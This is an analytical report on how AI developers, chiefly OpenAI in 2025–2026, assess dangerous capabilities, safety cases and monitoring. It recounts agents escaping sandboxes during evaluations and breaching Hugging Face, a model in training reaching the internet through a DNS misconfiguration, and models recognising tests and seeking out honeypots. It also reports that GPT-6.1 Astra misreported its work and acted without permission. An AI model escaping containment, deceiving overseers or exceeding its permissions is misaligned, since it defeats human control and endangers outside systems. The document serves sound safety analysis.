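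OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web, run code and carry out tasks for a user. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model has High capability in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe harm. OpenAI acknowledged in the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), its safety report on the model, that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could do this, but it treated the model as High anyway. Fortune (2025) reported that the safeguards included refusing prompts that might be meant to help someone make a bioweapon, and flagging suspicious requests for experts to review.

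OpenAI had some evidence. When it asked models to find the error in a laboratory protocol, ChatGPT agent scored higher than earlier models but lower than the median of 19 PhD scientists. On multiple-choice questions about practical know-how, it scored above 63%, the threshold for the top fifth of PhD experts, but below the 80% that experts reached by consensus. Seven specialists each spent three to five hours with a version that would not refuse their requests. They thought it could compress days of research into minutes, but it also made mistakes that could set a semi-experienced person back by months. These results leave the question open, but they give far more reason for doubt than merely saying that something might happen.

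OpenAI's other reason was that its previous models had already been close to the High threshold, and that several recent improvements could together take a model past it even if each looked minor. A developer that compared each new model only with the last one could call every step too small to matter, just as a board could ignore a fault by splitting it into 40 variants that are each improbable.

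The precaution soon became routine. OpenAI applied it to GPT-5 in almost the same words. Coulton's *OpenAI* (December 2025) reported that the company was assuming its new models could pose a high risk. In *Risky Business*, NTI, an organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommended the approach to other developers.

### A threshold that OpenAI judged its model had not reached

OpenAI did not give ChatGPT agent the same treatment at the Critical level. It asked experts from Signature Science, a national security company, to design scenarios in which the model might help create a new biological threat. Using a version without safeguards, the experts found that the model could pull together published work on modifying and creating such threats, but did not add significantly to existing resources for designing one that was new, feasible and dangerous. They rated none of its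 attempts as Critical.

How much this shows depends partly on how many attempts the experts made, and OpenAI does not give the number. If they tried 30 independent scenarios, a dangerous model that succeeds in one scenario in ten would have about a 4% chance of failing them all, while one that succeeds in one in a hundred would have a 74% chance. Seeing how the model failed gave the experts a better reason for confidence than the number of failures, because a model that summarises the literature without improving on it is probably some way from designing a new pathogen. With the High threshold, by contrast, some of the model's results were already close to those of experts.

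### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

In August 2026, OpenAI had to apply its rule to the Critical level. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. A model reaches this level if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and develop working ways to exploit them, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

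OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, based on preliminary results. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring the model for risky actions during training and testing as well as use. If it had waited for a firm finding, it would have kept running a possibly Critical model under weaker controls.

OpenAI had that finding by 1 September. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. The model might have seen some of those flaws in training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a well-defended web browser and took control of the computer running the browser.

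Two days later, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra, which its *Safety overview* (2026) called the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed. OpenAI's framework allowed this despite the Critical finding, because a Critical model may be released if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The decision therefore depended on the safeguards, which are also hard to test completely. When people tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks in tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relied on other layers, such as programs that monitor for misuse, to catch what the model failed to refuse, and initially limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

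### Why a clean result may show little

A test for a dangerous capability is useful only if it would probably detect the capability in a model that has it. AI developers have particular reason to doubt that their tests would, since testers may not find the best way to use a model. OpenAI calls its results a "lower bound" because other people may get more out of the same model with better prompts, further training, longer runs or extra software.

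OpenAI's tests of ChatGPT agent include two examples of why a poor result may not show a lack of ability. In the first, OpenAI built an imitation of an online shop's computer network and asked several models to steal data from it. None succeeded alone or with hints, but ChatGPT agent and two earlier models did so reliably when given part of the solution as computer code, so a test without that code would have made them look harmless. In the second, ChatGPT agent stopped carrying out long searches while SecureBio, an outside group, was testing its knowledge of biology. It began answering after about 15 seconds and scored below an older model. Testers who looked only at the scores might have mistaken this for a lack of ability.

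Long use can also reveal problems that short tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that staff using a model built for long tasks saw failures that the company's evaluations had not captured. OpenAI suspended access, built new tests from those failures, and then restored access to a limited group.

A further difficulty in testing how a model will behave, rather than what it can do, is that the model may recognise the test and behave better than it otherwise would. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well models recognise tests by mixing records of tests with records of ordinary use and asking models to tell them apart. Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of Google's strongest models, scored 0.83 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. People scored 0.92.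 A model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider the question unprompted, or act on the answer. But newer models are much more capable, so developers can't assume that the problem has gone away.

A test is less likely to reveal a fault if the model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model would break its restrictions in real use, and has a test that catches nine in ten such models. If the model passes, the developer's estimate should fall to about 1%. But if half the models that the test would have caught recognise it and behave well, the estimate should fall only to about 6%.

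OpenAI's tests of Astra show how hard such results are to interpret. After its agents attacked an outside company in July 2026, OpenAI built "honeypots", tests that tempt a model to break into the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests, and Astra in none. Sol's result shows that the tests can catch this behaviour. However, Astra might have been better than Sol at recognising a honeypot, and OpenAI does not report how often either model did.

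Such tests do sometimes find problems with a new model. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a blog post by thezvi, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model was less honest than Astra about what it had and hadn't done, and more inclined to go ahead without permission. So OpenAI's tests don't give clean results for every model, though they may still miss faults that a model can hide.

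### Test environments that did not stay closed

These tests also depended on the assumption that a model's actions could not affect anyone outside the test. Developers run dangerous tests in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate software from other systems. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a sandbox during a cyber evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

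In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), the research organisation METR reported that about 1,200 of the supposedly isolated agents had also exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files with each other, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation scored them.

OpenAI was testing whether its agents could break into well-defended computers, and it relied on the computers running the test to contain them. The better the agents were at breaking in, the less reason there was to trust those computers to hold them. A developer applying the rule-out standard here would assume that a model can escape until the developer has shown otherwise, and would add other protections before starting the test. Based on later testing, OpenAI believes that the safeguards in its products at the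 time would have prevented the attack.

Anthropic then checked its own records and found that its models had also breached real systems during evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that three organisations were breached and that the evaluations had been misconfigured. Anthropic later halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

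For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, on the models it meant to release. It said it wanted to harden its research systems and extend its monitoring before continuing. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI isolated untrusted code more strongly, tightened network restrictions and set up automated monitors to look for unauthorised access, data theft and attempts to get round safeguards. If staff receive an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary and can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

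The isolation failed again on 20 September. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that a model in training used a configuration error in DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a control that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

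OpenAI concluded in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it should not rely on sandboxing alone. It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, has teams of its strongest models try to escape, and monitors all internal uses that involve tools. Several layers are much safer than one only if they would fail for different reasons, as with the two safety arguments for particle colliders. An agent clever enough to find a gap in the network may also be able to mislead a monitor.

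### Written cases for going ahead

Until recently, AI developers rarely had to explain in writing, in a form others could challenge line by line, why they thought a model was safe enough. Engineers do this with safety cases, and in 2024 several groups proposed adapting them to AI. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible arguments into four kinds. A developer can argue that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, or that it can be trusted not to cause one even though it could. In the fourth kind, for much more powerful systems, people might defer to the advice of other AI systems that had proved credible.

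The rule-out tests support only the argument that a model is unable to cause the harm. OpenAI could not use that argument for cyberattacks once Astra had reached the Critical level, and had to argue from the model's behaviour and the controls around it instead. Those arguments are harder to make because they concern everything a model and its users might do.

Anthropic published sketches of safety cases in 2024. It thought a mathematical guarantee of safety was probably out of reach, but that a good case should give a clear argument that others could check, and ideally set an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. It expected a full case to need far more detailed measurements and perhaps hundreds of pages. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) discussed what still had to happen before such cases could have much influence on decisions. *Clear, Compelling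 Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) still describes the debate as "nascent".

After the second escape, OpenAI took up the idea in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning on their most advanced models. It calls full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complications that make AI harder to analyse than an aircraft or a nuclear plant.

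Several of OpenAI's guidelines deal with weaknesses in the evidence. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers should track whether models recognise when they are being tested, and set levels of recognition at which work has to stop. The automated graders that reward a model should not see its step-by-step reasoning, since a model rewarded for reasoning that looks good may learn to hide its intentions. Developers should also keep tamper-proof records of what agents did. The guidelines cover only training, so a company would need a separate argument for releasing a model.

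OpenAI also addressed the problem behind the *Challenger* disaster, in which the people who decided to launch had not heard the doubts. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers should review each case, and each should be able to veto the training run. The managers responsible for the run should be accountable for the case and for any incident, including in their performance reviews. If nobody responds to an urgent safety alert in time, the run should pause automatically.

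By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases, and it had brought in four outside organisations to examine some of its claims. As thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes, one of them, Apollo Research, is assessing whether models could secretly work against their developers. It will examine four claims:

- Training did not reward such behaviour.
- Strong tests do not bring it out.
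- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The claim about internal use depends on the claim about detection. If monitors could not detect a model's reasoning, they might have recorded no attempts even if there had been many. A safety case should include this dependence, because any doubt about the monitors also makes a clean record weaker evidence.

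Critics say that the outside assessors have too little access. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised them "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, its team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. An engineer with an unwelcome doubt would still have good reason to hesitate before raising it with assessors if her employer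 had to be involved.

### Which scenarios have to be on the list

A safety case is useful only for the dangers that someone thought to include. In 2025, OpenAI decided to track a capability in its framework if the risk was plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to reverse. Most of these criteria concern the danger itself, but whether a risk is measurable depends partly on how advanced testing methods are. OpenAI placed several capabilities that did not yet meet the criteria in a separate research category, including acting autonomously over long periods, undermining safeguards and deliberately underperforming in tests. The agents that attacked Hugging Face a year later had got round the barriers meant to contain them. OpenAI had already identified this kind of danger as a subject for further research, but had not given it the fixed thresholds and safeguards that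 it had for biology and cyberattacks.

The European Union leaves developers less choice. In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI that companies can sign to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories that develop the most advanced models must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. They must also look for other large-scale risks, such as those to public health, safety and fundamental rights, and work out scenarios for the risks they identify. They must then decide whether each risk is acceptable, using criteria set in advance and a safety margin for what they don't know.

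A signatory therefore can't leave out loss of control for lack of evidence. It can conclude that the risk is acceptably low, but only after analyzing it. It has more discretion over risks outside the four, and a regulator would have to ask how hard it had looked for them.

OpenAI's governance framework covers these duties and California's law on advanced AI. OpenAI applies it to models it has released and, in some cases, to models it uses internally, where the risk is that they get around human oversight. Including internal models matters because the 2026 escapes happened during testing and training, before any customer had the models.

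### Objections to the rule

Developers have ruled out some capabilities, despite the basic objection that nobody could meet such a standard. If every test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, as OpenAI says, no test can prove that a capability is absent. Anthropic nonetheless ruled some out for Claude Sonnet 3.7, and OpenAI judged ChatGPT agent to be below High capability in cyberattacks because it performed about as well as earlier models and made little progress breaking into a simulated shop without help. "Ruled out" here means that the model is far enough below the threshold to make a hidden ability unlikely, whereas a stricter sense would require evidence incompatible with one.

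This reply gets weaker as models improve, because fewer will be far below any threshold. When the companies announced their decisions on Opus 4 and Astra, they gave no probability below which they would consider a capability ruled out. They could choose one by comparing the burden of unnecessary safeguards with the harm from missing ones. A filter on questions about pathogens may be worthwhile at a much lower probability than cancelling a release would be.

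Outsiders may also be unable to tell whether a developer has followed the rule. One commentator complained in *ChatGPT Agent* that OpenAI did not say whether it had put in place the security controls it requires for a High model, and that its standard was too vague for outsiders to refute a claim that it had. Treating every model as High adds little safety if nobody can tell what the company does as a result.

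Another worry is that attention to speculative dangers takes time and money away from problems people have already seen. OpenAI's report on ChatGPT agent describes both kinds of problem. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice make a biological weapon. But in tests where an attacker hid instructions on a web page to make the agent fetch and leak private data, the agent resisted only 67% of the time, compared with 75% for an earlier system. These tests covered the model alone, without OpenAI's other protections, such as asking users to confirm some actions and restricting network access. The figures show a weakness that deserved work, but they don't show that work on biological risks took resources away from it. OpenAI also withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 because of faults it had observed.

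The harm from delay is easier to document. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's new security requirements after the Hugging Face attack caused significant costs and delays to research. The wider monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered. Safety research was delayed too, although OpenAI prioritized it when moving work to the new systems. OpenAI also warned that its checks on Astra would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including the work of people defending computers against attack. If a filter delays their discovery of a flaw by a month, criminals have another month to exploit it, a loss that a developer overlooks if it considers only the harm its model might do.

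The delay also hurts a careful company more if its rivals don't wait. On 1 December 2026, the Greek outlet InfoCom reported in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* that OpenAI had asked for common standards, under which each company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before its models passed an agreed limit on capability. OpenAI said it had paused its own training without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Anthropic had also delayed the initial training of new models by six weeks, but said the delay was unrelated to any safety incident.

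OpenAI did not settle who would enforce the limits. It proposed basing them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that laboratories can't easily compare their figures and that the measure misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become more dangerous without crossing a limit, and outsiders cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published so far. For the first limit, OpenAI mainly wants companies to show that they can still monitor what their models are doing. It has found this monitoring harder as the models become more capable.
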